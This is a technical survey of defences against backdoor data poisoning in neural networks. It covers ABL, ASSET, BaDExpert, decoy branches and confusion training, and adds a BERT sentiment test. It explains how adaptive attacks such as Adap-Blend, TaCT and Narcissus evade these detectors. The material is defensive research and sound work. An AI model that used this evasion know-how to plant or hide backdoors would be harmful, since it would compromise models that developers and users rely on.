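Networks usually learn a backdoor before they learn the real task. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the training loss. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on the poison samples than on the clean ones, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes over the data. Stronger attacks made the loss fall faster. It makes sense that poison samples are learned sooner, because a trigger gives the model one simple clue to the label, while an ordinary class contains hard examples as well as easy ones.

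The obvious response is to delete the samples with the lowest loss after a few passes, but Li and colleagues found that this doesn't work. Some individual poison samples still have a high loss at that point, and certain attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 samples. If the defender waits until after about 20 passes, many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore widens the gap by replacing the usual loss in the early phase with

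sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the ordinary loss on a sample and γ is 0.5. While ℓ is above 0.5, training lowers it as usual. Once ℓ drops below 0.5, the sign flips and the next update pushes it back up. Clean images hover around the threshold, but the loss on poison samples falls so quickly that they escape below it. At the end of this phase, the method isolates the 1% of the training set with the lowest loss.

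In the second phase, training minimises the loss on the other 99% minus the loss on the isolated samples. The subtraction makes the model worse at predicting the isolated samples' labels, so it unlearns the link between the trigger and the target class. Most of the poison may still be in the other 99%, but Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data was enough to remove a backdoor when half of the training set was poison. The method needs no trusted images.

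The method needs the isolated set to be mostly poison, and Li and colleagues assumed a poison rate well above 1%. A 0.3% attack on CIFAR-10 has 150 poison samples, but the method isolates 500 images, so at least 350 of them are clean. The method also fails when the model is slow to fit the poison, because easy clean images then reach a low loss first. It isolates and unlearns those images, while the second phase trains on the poison as if it were ordinary data.

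An attacker can cause this with cover samples, which stop the trigger alone from predicting the target class and so force the model to learn a more complicated rule. In the 2023 comparison by Qi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, the ASR after ABL was still 99.9% for Adap-Patch and 95.1% for Adap-Blend. A model can also be slow to learn clean-label attacks, because the image content already predicts the label and the trigger adds little. SIG was one of the three attacks in the 2021 experiments whose loss was not yet near zero after two passes.

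### ASSET: two opposed objectives

Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *ASSET*, rely on a contrast between trusted and suspect images that doesn't depend on the speed of learning. They train a detector model with two opposed objectives. One lowers a loss on the reserved clean set, and the other raises the same loss on the suspect data. The clean images in the suspect data resemble the reserved ones, so the two effects roughly cancel for them. Nothing lowers the loss on the poison samples, so it ends up high. If C is the reserved clean set, D̃ the suspect dataset and *f*(*x*) the detector's output for an image, the problem is

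minimise over θ: (1/|C|) Σ L_min(*f*(*x*)) − (1/|D̃|) Σ L_max(*f*(*x*))

where the first sum runs over C and the second over D̃.

The loss can do without labels. The detector gives each image *k* raw class scores, and ASSET uses their variance:

L_var(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ (*f*ᵢ(*x*) − *f̄*(*x*))²

where *f̄* is the average of the scores. Lowering this loss makes the scores flat, so that the detector favours no class. Raising it makes the scores uneven. Clean images should therefore end up with flat scores and poison samples with uneven ones. If the suspect data have labels, Pan and colleagues raise the usual classification loss instead, which gives good results sooner, but they still use the variance on the clean set.

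On their own, the two objectives fail at low poison rates, because each batch contains very few poison samples and an update that raises the batch's average loss hardly affects them. The objectives also fail on attacks that take many passes to learn, because by then a large network can memorise which images belong to which set and give every suspect image a high loss. In a BadNets test at a poison rate of 5%, the two objectives alone had a TPR of 39.0% at an FPR of 37.3%, about as good as flagging at random. At a poison rate of 20%, the TPR was 96.6%.

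Pan and colleagues solve this with an inner loop, which picks out the most likely poison samples in each batch so that the detector raises the loss only on those. The defender first trains a model on the suspect data in the ordinary way, then trains a small network with 128 hidden units on that model's outputs to predict 0 for reserved clean images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean images appear under both labels, so the network's predictions for them are uncertain, but poison samples are always labelled 1. The network is small because a large one would memorise the two sets. With the inner loop, the TPR in the 5% test rose to 99.5%.

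One step of the complete procedure looks like this:

1. Take a batch of reserved clean images and update the detector to lower the variance of its scores on them.
2. Take a batch of suspect images, run the inner loop and keep the images whose scores are clear outliers.
3. Update the detector to raise the loss on those images.

The inner loop doesn't have to find all the poison, as long as most of what it keeps is poison. Its cut-off adapts to the distribution of scores in each batch, because the number of poison samples varies between batches.

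After the last step, the detector computes a loss for every sample and needs a threshold to separate poison from clean samples. Fitting two Gaussians to the losses often fails when there is little poison, because the fit splits the clean samples into two groups. ASSET sets aside the half of the dataset with the highest losses, which should contain all the poison if no more than half of the data is poison. It fits a single Gaussian to the other half and flags every sample whose density under that Gaussian is below 10⁻⁶. If the standard deviation is between 0.1 and 1, the flagged samples have losses more than five standard deviations above the mean. Unlike Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE, ASSET doesn't require the defender to guess the poison rate.

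Pan and colleagues also argue that if poisoned images never occur naturally, the distributions of clean and poisoned images do not overlap, so Le Cam's bound, a classical result, implies that some detector separates them without error. Like Corollary 5, this shows that a good detector exists but not that a given training procedure will find it. They leave for future work whether the alternating updates converge, and how fast.

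### How ASSET performed

The table gives average TPR / FPR in per cent on CIFAR-10 in three training settings. Pan and colleagues ran all the detectors themselves and gave the same 1,000 trusted images to each one that can use them. Beatrix, in the last column, looks for unusual correlations between a network's internal activations.

| Setting | Attacks | ASSET | Confusion training | Best other detector |
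|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, from scratch | 7 | 95.8 / 1.5 | 83.5 / 5.0 | 70.4 / 1.5 (Beatrix) |
| Self-supervised | 3 | 95.0 / 0.5 | cannot run | 25.7 / 6.1 (Beatrix) |
| Transfer learning | 4 | 97.2 / 0.5 | 63.8 / 5.3 | 70.4 / 11.3 (SPECTRE) |

In the supervised setting, one attack accounts for the whole gap in TPR between ASSET and confusion training. On the other six attacks, confusion training averaged slightly higher, at 97.5% against 96.4%. Its FPR was about three times ASSET's, perhaps partly because it had 1,000 clean images instead of its usual 2,000. When four attacks were planted at once, each in a different class, the average TPR was 95.2% for ASSET and 93.7% for confusion training. Every other detector missed more than half of the poison from at least one of the four attacks.

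The exception is Narcissus, a clean-label attack that needed only 25 poison samples. Its trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker optimises until the network treats it as strong evidence for the target class. Confusion training found none of the 25 samples, and neither did a detector based on ABL's early losses. ASSET found 23, and the ASR fell from 99.7% to 9.7%. Pan and colleagues explain that the trigger is entangled with the ordinary features of the target class. When confusion training breaks the link between those features and the label, it also breaks the link between the trigger and the label. ASSET needs only a difference between the poisoned images and the reserved clean ones that the detector can learn, so the trigger doesn't have to survive such damage.

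The two detectors also differ at high poison rates. Pan and colleagues planted between 25 and 25,000 poison samples with BadNets and with Blend, and ASSET left 17 or fewer in the dataset in each of the ten tests. Confusion training did about as well up to a rate of 5%, but it left 3,659 of the 10,000 Blend samples at 20% and missed all 25,000 samples with each attack at 50%. This is probably because its settings suit low rates; Qi and colleagues had tested it at rates up to 10%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to go higher, so this weakness probably matters less than the failure on Narcissus.

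ASSET performed worst on WaNet, the warping attack. It caught 90.7% of the poison at an FPR of 8.1%, which left about 465 poison samples, but the ASR after retraining was only 1.9%. By contrast, confusion training caught 98.1% of the poison from Blend at a poison rate of 5%, but the ASR was still 31.3%.

### Data without labels, and other settings

A test that compares predictions with labels can't run on unlabelled data, which is the norm in self-supervised learning. There, a network learns to represent images from the images alone, for instance by giving two altered copies of the same picture similar representations. Developers then train a final layer on a small labelled set. An attacker can poison the unlabelled images without touching the labelled ones, and the backdoor carries over to the finished classifier. ASSET can search the unlabelled images for poison because its variance loss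 depends only on the detector's own scores.

Pan and colleagues tested three attacks on a network trained with SimCLR, a common self-supervised method. The strongest attack, CTRL, hides its trigger in the frequencies of the image's colour channels. ASSET found 97.4% of CTRL's poison samples and reduced the ASR from 81.4% to 2.5%. Beatrix found 73.4%, and no other detector reached 40%.

The other two attacks pasted a chequerboard or a coloured square on half of the images in the target class, and neither worked well. Without a defence, the poisoned models assigned 404 and 435 triggered test images to the target class, compared with 79 for a model trained on clean data. ASSET still found over 91% of the poison and reduced these counts to 100 and 87. The remaining detectors found less than 10% of the poison, presumably because a backdoor that barely works leaves few traces in an ordinary model.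 Results were similar with three other self-supervised methods and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the TPR never fell below 88%.

The variance loss requires the defender to choose a number of scores, but a defender with unlabelled data may not know how many classes the finished classifier will have. The choice made little difference for CTRL, where the TPR stayed between 92.6% and 97.4% with 5 to 1,000 scores, although the FPR rose to 2.8% at 1,000.

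In transfer learning, the defender starts from a network that someone else trained and fine-tunes it on a smaller, possibly poisoned dataset. Poison and clean samples separate less clearly because the network already has well-formed features and changes less during training. This makes detectors that look for groups in the latent representation less effective. Confusion training was also unreliable, and it flagged nothing when only the last layer was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with Blend poison.

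The gap was much smaller on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, where confusion training had an average TPR of 94.0% and ASSET 96.8%. Small differences in TPR still mattered. Against Blend, confusion training found 98.7% of the poison and the ASR after retraining was 90.2%, while ASSET found 99.6% and the ASR was 1.4%.

Pan and colleagues ran one test on text, using the language model BERT and SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The trigger, a string of four nonsense words, appeared in 10% of the training examples. ASSET found all the poison at an FPR of 3.8%, and the ASR dropped to 10.3%. Activation Clustering found 79.8% of the poison at an FPR of 18.1%. The test shows that ASSET can run on text, but because the trigger was conspicuous and the poison rate high, it is little evidence of how well ASSET handles subtler attacks.

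### What ASSET needs

ASSET can work with a much smaller clean set than confusion training needs. With ten clean images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, ASSET found 98.2% of the BadNets samples at an FPR of 1.0%.

Where the images come from matters more. Pan and colleagues used clean images from other datasets to search CIFAR-10 for BadNets poison. With images from CIFAR-100, which are similar in style, the TPR was 98.6%. With photographs from STL-10, it was 87.3%, at an FPR of 3.2%. With traffic signs from GTSRB, the detector flagged every clean CIFAR-10 image and none of the poison. The clean CIFAR-10 images did not resemble the traffic signs, so the two objectives did not cancel for them.

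Poison in the clean set is equally harmful. One poison sample among 1,000 trusted images lowered the TPR from 99.5% to 85.4%, and ten lowered it to 0.2%.

On a 2080 Ti graphics card, ASSET took about an hour for CIFAR-10, half of it for the ordinary model that the inner loop requires, while confusion training took an hour and 45 minutes.

Pan and colleagues also tested ASSET against an attacker who knows the defence. They trained an ASSET detector and added faint noise to each poison sample until the detector gave it a low loss. When the attacker knew all the details, including the clean set and the network architectures, the TPR fell to 60.6% for BadNets and 36.0% for Narcissus. The noise also weakened some of the triggers, and the ASR after retraining stayed above 20% for three of the seven attacks, with BadNets the highest at 58.3%. Unlearning the flagged samples, as ABL does, brought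 the ASR below 4% for all seven. In one case, however, the detector had flagged 37.3% of the clean images, and unlearning them cut the accuracy from 93.9% to 71.2%.

The attacker did much worse after optimising the noise against a ResNet18 when the defender used a VGG16. Every ASR after retraining was below 9%. Keeping the architecture secret helped, but a defender can't rely on secrecy if a standard network is the obvious choice.

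### BaDExpert: a filter for inputs

None of these methods helps a defender who downloads a trained model but never sees its training data. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023), from the Princeton group that developed confusion training, adapted the idea behind that method to this case.

The defender copies the suspect model M and fine-tunes the copy at a low learning rate on reserved clean images, each mislabelled as the next class in the list. The copy, which Xie and colleagues call the backdoor expert, B, soon stops recognising ordinary images but still assigns images with the trigger to the target class. In the simplest version of the filter, M and B both classify every input that arrives after deployment. If their predictions match, the input probably contains the trigger, and the filter rejects it.

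The full version adds a third model, M′, which is another copy of M fine-tuned on the same clean images with their correct labels. This keeps the normal function and weakens the backdoor. If M assigns the input *x* to class *ỹ*, the filter computes

score(*x*) = Conf_M′(*ỹ* | *x*) / Conf_B(*ỹ* | *x*)

where Conf is the probability that a model gives to that class. A triggered input should have a low score, because B is confident in the target class and M′ is not. The filter rejects inputs whose score falls below a threshold. If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated, this ratio would be the best possible test, by a standard result in statistics called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. They aren't, so Xie and colleagues adjust the rule slightly in practice.

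BaDExpert and confusion training both use wrong labels to destroy a model's normal function and then treat agreement as a sign of a backdoor. Confusion training includes a suspect batch in every update, which keeps teaching the model the backdoor. BaDExpert has no suspect data, so it relies on gentle fine-tuning to leave the backdoor intact. It also compares B's prediction with another model's instead of with a dataset label. Its wrong labels don't have to change at every step, because a copy that learns to predict the next class still disagrees with M on clean images. The main practical difference is that BaDExpert protects a deployed model from triggered inputs but leaves the backdoor in place and doesn't show which training samples introduced it.

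Xie and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 2,000 clean images and twelve attacks. They measured its AUROC, the chance that the filter scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. The filter averaged 99.0%, with a low of 96.1%, while the best of the four rival detectors averaged 83.5%. With the filter in place, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 5.1%, and ACC fell from 93.2% to 92.3% because the filter also rejected some clean inputs. Three of the attacks changed the model after its original training, in one case by overwriting some of its weights, so searching the original training data could not have detected them.

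The filter also worked on VGG16, where confusion training often failed. Its average AUROC there was 98.3% over eight attacks. BaDExpert only has to fine-tune an already trained model, which probably makes it less sensitive to the architecture. On ImageNet it used about 6,000 clean images, the ASR stayed below 5%, and accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. It was somewhat weaker with much smaller clean sets. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 95% with 400 images and 90% with 200.

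AUROCs were above 99% for Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch. The most damaging attack in the study reduced the AUROC to 87.0%. It used one trigger for the poison samples and a different one at deployment, which the attacker had optimised to get a weak response from B. The changed trigger also worked less well on the unprotected model, with an ASR of 73.5%.

### A decoy branch for the backdoor

The early learning that ABL exploits can also help prevent a backdoor from entering the part of a network that the defender wants to keep. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a short branch before training that runs from the input directly to the final classifier, parallel to the main network. The branch has two or three layers in the main experiments and six transformer blocks for vision transformers, half as many as the main network. The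 branch absorbs the backdoor during training, and the defender then deletes the branch.

This works because a short branch learns simple patterns quickly. Zhu and colleagues compared the size of the training signal (the gradient at the class scores) in the two branches. The signals were equal at the start, but within six passes over the data, the signal from poison samples was more than 20 times as strong in the short branch as in the other branch for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as strong for SIG. For clean samples the ratio stayed close to one.

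Left alone, the main network would eventually learn the backdoor as well. The method therefore adds four terms to the loss after the first pass:

- One pushes the feature vectors of the two branches in different directions.
- One pushes their predictions apart.
- One keeps each branch away from the other branch's average features for the same class in the previous pass.
- One keeps the short branch close to its own earlier average, so that it holds on to the trigger.

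The network's prediction during training is a weighted average of the predictions P_o from the main network and P_h from the short branch. The main network's weight is

w_o = E(P_o) / (E(P_o) + E(P_h))

where E is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the less certain branch gets more weight. This protects the accuracy of the main network. If the short branch has already learned an easy clean image, the main network is still uncertain about it, gets more weight and learns it too. The same rule would pass the backdoor on to the main network, but the term that separates the predictions discourages it from copying the target class.

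On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18, the decoy branch lowered the average ASR over ten attacks from 94.5% to 0.4%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.4%. The ASR for Narcissus, one of the ten attacks, was 0.3% with the decoy. ABL's average ASR over the ten attacks was 28.2%. On CIFAR-100, the decoy lowered the average ASR over five attacks from 96.2% to 0.01%. It also did little harm when there was no poison. A smaller network trained on clean CIFAR-10 data reached an accuracy of 90.4% with the decoy, compared with 91.2% without a defence and 70.4% with ABL, which isolates and unlearns some samples even when none are poisoned.

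The low ASRs do not show that the main network classifies poison samples correctly, because ASR counts only predictions of the target class. The main network learns to avoid the short branch's answer for a poison sample, but it is not guaranteed to find the correct one. For example, it might avoid classifying a triggered stop sign as a speed limit sign but still fail to recognise it as a stop sign. Zhu and colleagues describe a BadNets image that the main network assigned, with near certainty, to a class that was neither the target nor the correct one.

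A more serious concern is that the defense is sensitive to the size of the branch. After a WaNet attack, the ASR was 1.3% with two layers, but 81.7% with one and 80.4% with three. Results were similar for Dynamic, the attack with a different trigger for each image. A branch that is too small can't capture a complicated trigger, and if the branch is too large, the weighting sends the poison back to the main network. Both attacks also include cover samples, which make the trigger harder to capture. Zhu and colleagues match the branch to the main network by a fixed rule and suggest adjusting it for new attacks, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the ASR and so can't tell whether an adjustment is needed.

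Most of their experiments also used a poison rate of 10%, and none used a rate below 1%. The short branch captures the backdoor more slowly when there is less poison, so the results may not hold for the 0.3% attacks on which Qi and colleagues tested confusion training. Three attacks designed with knowledge of the decoy reached ASRs of at most 1.9%. Each time, the attacker had optimised the trigger on one trained network, and the trigger's effect did not transfer to the new network that the defender trained from scratch.

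### Requirements and outputs

The table gives the computation each method needs as a multiple of one ordinary training run. The figures for ABL, confusion training and ASSET cover only the search for poison, so the defender still has to train a final model. The decoy figure includes that training. Confusion training has a range because Qi and colleagues measured a lower multiple than Pan and colleagues did.

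| Method | Training signal | Trusted images | Labels on suspect data | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | Loss falls unusually early | None | Needed | 0.5 | Isolated samples, then a repaired model |
| Confusion training | Prediction still matches the label after training on wrong labels | 2,000 | Needed | 2 to 3.5 | List of flagged samples |
| ASSET | Loss stays high because no trusted image offsets it | 1,000, though 10 sufficed in one test | Not needed | 2 | List of flagged samples |
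| BaDExpert | Copy trained on wrong labels still agrees with the original | 2,000, with labels | No suspect data used | Two short fine-tunings, then three models per input | Filter for inputs at deployment |
| Decoy branch | A short parallel branch learns the trigger first | None | Needed | 1.3 | Model without the branch |

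## Poison designed to escape detection

Every detector described so far depends on an assumption about how poison samples differ from clean ones, and under the threat model the attacker can know that assumption in advance. Latent-separation detectors assume that poison forms its own group in the model's representations. Confusion training assumes that a model can still fit the poison when it can no longer perform the ordinary task, that poison looks different from clean data, and that the clean set contains no triggers. It has withstood most of the attacks that challenge these assumptions, but it fails against at least one, which uses only 25 images.

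### Hiding among clean samples

Poison from an ordinary backdoor attack is easy to cluster because the trigger alone decides the label. Attackers can change this by adding cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. TaCT, an attack that Tang and colleagues published alongside their SCAn detector, uses cover samples to tie the trigger to a single source class. When Qi and colleagues ran TaCT on CIFAR-10, they put the trigger on 150 pictures of cars and gave these the attacker's label. They also put it on 150 pictures of dogs and horses but left those labels correct. Relying only on the trigger would make the model get the dogs and horses wrong, so it has to recognise the car as well.

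TaCT narrows the gap between poison and clean samples but doesn't close it. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (2022), the conference version of the paper that introduced Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, Qi, Xie and colleagues found that the two groups stay visibly apart if the defender trains with standard data augmentation. They attribute the gap to two causes, and designed the Adap attacks to remove both. First, the model learns an excessively strong signal for the trigger, because that signal has to outweigh everything else in the image. Second, the model learns the backdoor as a separate shortcut that ignores the image's content, so training doesn't push it to represent poison and clean samples alike.

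In an Adap attack, the attacker adds the trigger to random images from every class and then sets each label by chance:

L(*x*, *y*) = *t* with probability 1 − η, and *y* with probability η

where *t* is the target class and *y* the correct label. The images that keep their correct label are the cover samples. In the tests of confusion training, η was 1/2 for Adap-Patch and 2/3 for Adap-Blend. A model can't fit the cover samples if the trigger signal always wins, or if it ignores the content of triggered images. It has to combine the trigger with details of each picture, so its representations of poison samples come to resemble those of ordinary images. The attacker also varies the trigger from one poison sample to the next, which scatters the samples further.

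Cover samples weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts weakened triggers in the training data and uses the full trigger on the deployed model, but this doesn't always make up for the whole drop in attack success rate (ASR). On CIFAR-10, the plain Blend attack had an ASR of 93.5%, compared with 84.8% for Adap-Blend at the same poison rate. On GTSRB, Adap-Patch reached only 53.4%.

The table shows the share of poison samples that each detector caught (TPR, in per cent) in the experiments of Qi and colleagues.

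| Dataset and attack | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Confusion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 25.3 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 77.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 51.6 | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 96.2 |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 98.7 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 | 98.5 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 64.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.2 |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 43.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |

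Activation Clustering and SCAn detected none of the Adap poison on either dataset. Both first test whether a class contains two groups, and if they detect only one, they miss all the poison in that class. The results for TaCT depend more on the dataset than on the attack. SCAn detected all of the TaCT poison in the traffic sign dataset but none in CIFAR-10, where its assumption that every class varies in the same way is harder to defend.

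Confusion training depends on what a model predicts for a triggered image when it can no longer interpret the rest of the picture, not on where the poison lies in the representation. In Adap-Blend, a third of the triggered training images have the target label. The others are cover samples spread over all ten classes, with less than 7% in each. The best guess from the trigger alone is therefore still the target class, which matches the labels of the poison samples and contradicts those of nearly all the cover samples. The cover samples should then have a high loss and drop out of the later rounds, leaving a stronger link between the trigger and the target. This explanation is inferred from the algorithm and wasn't measured directly, but it fits the last column of the table.

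Later results from another group are consistent with these. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, present TellTale, a rival detector that analyses how each sample's loss changes during training. They planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 that works for only one source class, with a poison rate of 2% and twice as many cover samples as poison samples. Confusion training caught 96.8% of the poison at an FPR of 2.35%. They had no reason to favour a competing method, so this result is more persuasive than another test by confusion training's developers would be.

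### Labels that depend on the true class

Confusion training should work less well when the trigger alone doesn't predict a particular label. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker labels triggered images from class *i* as class *i* + 1. A backdoored CIFAR-10 model must recognise a car and then, because of the trigger, classify it as a bird. If the confusion step completely removed the model's ability to recognise cars, it would also disable this backdoor.

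Qi and colleagues ran the attack on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 1%, or 500 poison samples. Confusion training caught 86.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean samples. The retrained model had an attack success rate of 5.7% and a clean accuracy of 93.3%. About 67 poison samples remained in the training set, which is more than enough for some attacks with a single target class. But in an all-to-all attack, the model has to learn a separate rule for each of the ten classes, and an average of seven examples per rule may be too few.

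They suggest that the detector did this well because poison samples always lie outside the distribution of clean data, so a model can fit them even while the confusion batches stop it from fitting clean images. The training loss partly supports this idea. The confusion batches contain only images without the trigger, so the loss does not penalise a model for continuing to recognise cars when the trigger is present.

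Part of the shortfall may come from the final step, which narrows the search to suspicious classes. The all-to-all attack spreads its poison across every class instead of concentrating it in a single target class, so each class holds about 50 poison samples among 5,000 images. Clearing one class by mistake would account for about 50 of the 67 misses.

Qi and colleagues also count Dynamic, WaNet and ISSBA as tests of this assumption, because their triggers depend on the content of each image. ISSBA, for example, hides a different, nearly invisible pattern in each one. Confusion training caught 96.5% to 100% of the poison from these attacks. But all three send every triggered image to the same class, so the inference model doesn't have to recognise the original content to reproduce the label. The all-to-all attack is a harder test, and confusion training's lower TPR on it is consistent with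 that.

### Triggers that resemble clean data

Most triggers add something that doesn't occur in clean images, such as a sticker, a faint overlay or a warp, but an attacker can instead rotate the image, which adds nothing. Qi and colleagues tested this attack on CIFAR-10, again with 500 poison samples. Confusion training caught 83.6% of them at a false positive rate of 2.8%, leaving about 82. After retraining, the attack success rate was 7.2% and accuracy on clean images was 92.9%.

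The TPRs for rotation and the all-to-all attack are lower than any in the main evaluation, though both results pass the paper's cut-offs for detection and defence. The paper doesn't give the ASR of either attack without a defence, so it's hard to know how strong the backdoors were before filtering. A rotated car also looks different from the upright cars in most photographs, so the model can learn the rotation as a signal separate from the features that make the object a car.

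Narcissus, a clean-label attack, removes that separation because its trigger imitates the features of the target class. In Pan and colleagues' tests, confusion training missed all 25 of its poison samples. Gao and colleagues repeated the test with the attack's published code, a ResNet18 and the same poison rate of 0.05% on CIFAR-10. Without a defence, the ASR was 98.0%. Confusion training caught three of the 25 poison samples (12%) and wrongly flagged about 4,150 clean images, an FPR of 8.3%. Flagging images at random at that rate would have caught two poison samples on average, so the detector did hardly better than chance.

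Both groups were promoting their own detectors, so some caution is warranted. But they worked independently, and confusion training did well in other tests they ran, so a careless set-up is an unlikely explanation.

The likely cause is the confusion batch. Suppose the target class is "bird". A clean set of 2,000 CIFAR-10 images contains about 200 birds, and each update gives the birds in its batch random labels other than "bird". The inference model therefore learns to treat bird features as evidence against the label "bird". The Narcissus trigger consists of features that a network associates with birds, so it also becomes evidence against "bird". The poison samples are labelled "bird", but the model predicts a different label, so the detector classifies them as clean. This expands on the explanation by Pan and colleagues that the trigger is entangled with the ordinary features of the class.

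SIG and CL are also clean-label attacks, and confusion training found all of their poison in the original experiments, so correct labels do not explain why detection fails here. The SIG and CL triggers do not imitate the target class in the same way, so the confusion batches do not stop the model from learning them.

A second weakness is that confusion training depends on the order in which models learn, because it keeps only the samples with the lowest loss after each round, down to 1% of the dataset. Gao and colleagues found that the loss on Narcissus poison was always higher than on clean images over 400 passes through the data, whereas it was always lower for an ordinary backdoor with a white square as the trigger. Poison this hard to fit would probably be discarded early, so later rounds could not amplify it. The small number of samples may also contribute, since 25 is half the lowest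 number that Qi and colleagues tested, and the TPR for some attacks had already begun to fall at 50.

### Triggers in the clean set

The clean set matters so much because confusion training gives each of its images enormous weight. On average, the loss counts a clean-set image

(λ − 1) · |D̃| / |C|

times as heavily as an image in the suspect data, where |D̃| is the number of suspect images and |C| the number of clean ones. With λ = 20, 50,000 suspect images and 2,000 clean ones, the ratio is 19 × 25 = 475. One triggered image in the clean set would therefore count about three times as much as all 150 poison samples of a 0.3% attack put together. Its random labels would push the model to ignore the trigger.

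The ratio falls to about 5 in the last round as the detector discards suspect data, but the detector may already have removed the poison by then. The real effect could be smaller than expected from these numbers, because the network might learn the one contaminated image as an exception without changing its general response to the trigger.

Qi and colleagues did not measure the effect of contamination in the clean set. The closest evidence comes from ASSET, a related method, which missed nearly all the poison when ten of its 1,000 trusted images were poisoned. Confusion training uses its clean set differently, so this result may not apply to it.

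Cover samples make contamination harder to avoid. If a defender drew 2,000 images at random from a CIFAR-10 set with Adap-Blend poison, they would get about six poison samples and twelve cover samples. Someone checking the labels could remove the six poison samples but would struggle to spot the cover samples, which are labelled correctly and have only a faint overlay as their trigger. Training on those cover samples would teach the inference model to disregard the trigger it is supposed to expose. Even with label checks, the defender still needs a clean set from a source that the attacker can't reach.

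### How demanding these tests were

Qi and colleagues chose attacks because each one plausibly challenges an assumption of confusion training, but they did not optimise any poison against the detector's loss. They mostly reused attacks that others had designed for other purposes. TaCT and the Adap attacks suppress latent separation, which confusion training doesn't need. The all-to-all attack dates from the 2017 BadNets paper, and rotation was already a published trigger.

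Pan and colleagues tested ASSET more severely, against poison optimised to get past a copy of the detector. An equivalent test of confusion training would alter the poison until a copy of the inference model stopped reproducing the poison's labels. The attacker would not know the random labels or the exact clean images, but could run the procedure on similar images. It would be difficult to keep the backdoor strong, since a model must still learn the altered poison during ordinary training. Narcissus shows that this is possible, since it combines an ASR of 98% with a detection rate near zero, even though the researchers did not tune it against confusion training in either retest.

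Qi and colleagues describe confusion training as an empirical defence without a certified guarantee and expect that their own analysis may inspire stronger attacks. A theorem in their appendix covers only a simplified linear model and does not extend to neural networks in general. The high TPRs in their tables therefore show how the detector performs against a fixed list of attacks, not how far an attacker who adapts to it could reduce the TPR.

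Some defences come with guarantees. One approach trains an ensemble of classifiers so that changing a limited number of training examples provably can't change the prediction. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* points out that this works only if features found in many examples are enough for good accuracy. In real datasets, many useful features appear in only a few images, so the guarantee covers very little poison if the defender also wants competitive accuracy.

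### Backdoors and natural features

A stronger detector would still need assumptions. In the same paper, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that a trigger is just another feature of the data, and that nobody can tell it apart from the other features without knowing how clean data are distributed.

They support this with examples from ImageNet. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the label "cat". Models trained on these pictures tended to classify other objects with hats as cats. The poisoned pictures are fairly realistic and correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. In another example, they left the training data unchanged and found that adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a normally trained model predict "tennis ball". Earlier work had found that antlers have the same effect for the deer class in CIFAR-10.

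A dataset could contain pictures of cats in hats because an attacker pasted the hats on, or because the photographers happened to like cats in hats. If both produce the same dataset, a method that receives only the dataset must return the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Statisticians avoid this problem by assuming something about the clean data, for instance that it follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution. No comparable description exists for natural images.

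Other evidence suggests that such features are common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most known types of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data. For example, a small patch acts as a trigger in a normally trained VGG16. Finding a working trigger in a model therefore does not show that anyone poisoned its training data.

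The hat argument is weaker against a defender with a clean set. If 20% of the suspect cats wear hats but almost none of the trusted ones do, the difference is visible. Confusion training and ASSET use this extra information. But the defender has to assume that the clean set represents the clean part of the suspect data. If the suspect data contain a harmless group of hatted cats that the clean set lacks, confusion training may keep the link between hats and cats and flag those pictures as poison. The detector can detect a difference between the two sets but can't determine whether an attacker caused it.

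Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by their assumptions and give a way to defeat each group. Cover samples defeat methods that rely on poisoned and clean samples separating in latent space, the hat trigger defeats those that rely on the trigger being small or simple, and clean-label poison defeats those that rely on poison being useless for learning the ordinary task. They then propose their own assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset.

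To define strength, they treat a feature φ as a yes-or-no property of an image, such as "contains a red square". Let *g*_φ(*k*) be the average output of models trained on exactly *k* examples with that feature, measured on other examples that have it. The output here is the margin by which a model prefers the labelled class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

*s*_φ(*k*) = *g*_φ(*k* + 1) − *g*_φ(*k*)

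If *p* training examples carry the trigger, the assumption is that for some δ > 0

*s*_trigger(α*p*) ≥ δ + *s*_φ(α*p*)

for every other feature φ that also appears in *p* examples. The number α is the share of the dataset on which the defender trains each of many test models.

The argument for this assumption starts from what a successful backdoor must do. Without poison, a model should rarely give triggered images the attacker's label, so *g*(0) is small. With all the poison, it usually should, so *g*(*p*) is large. The curve must therefore rise steeply somewhere between 0 and *p*. If some natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's. Narcissus makes it less certain that *g*(0) is small, because its trigger consists of features that already count towards the target class before any poisoning.

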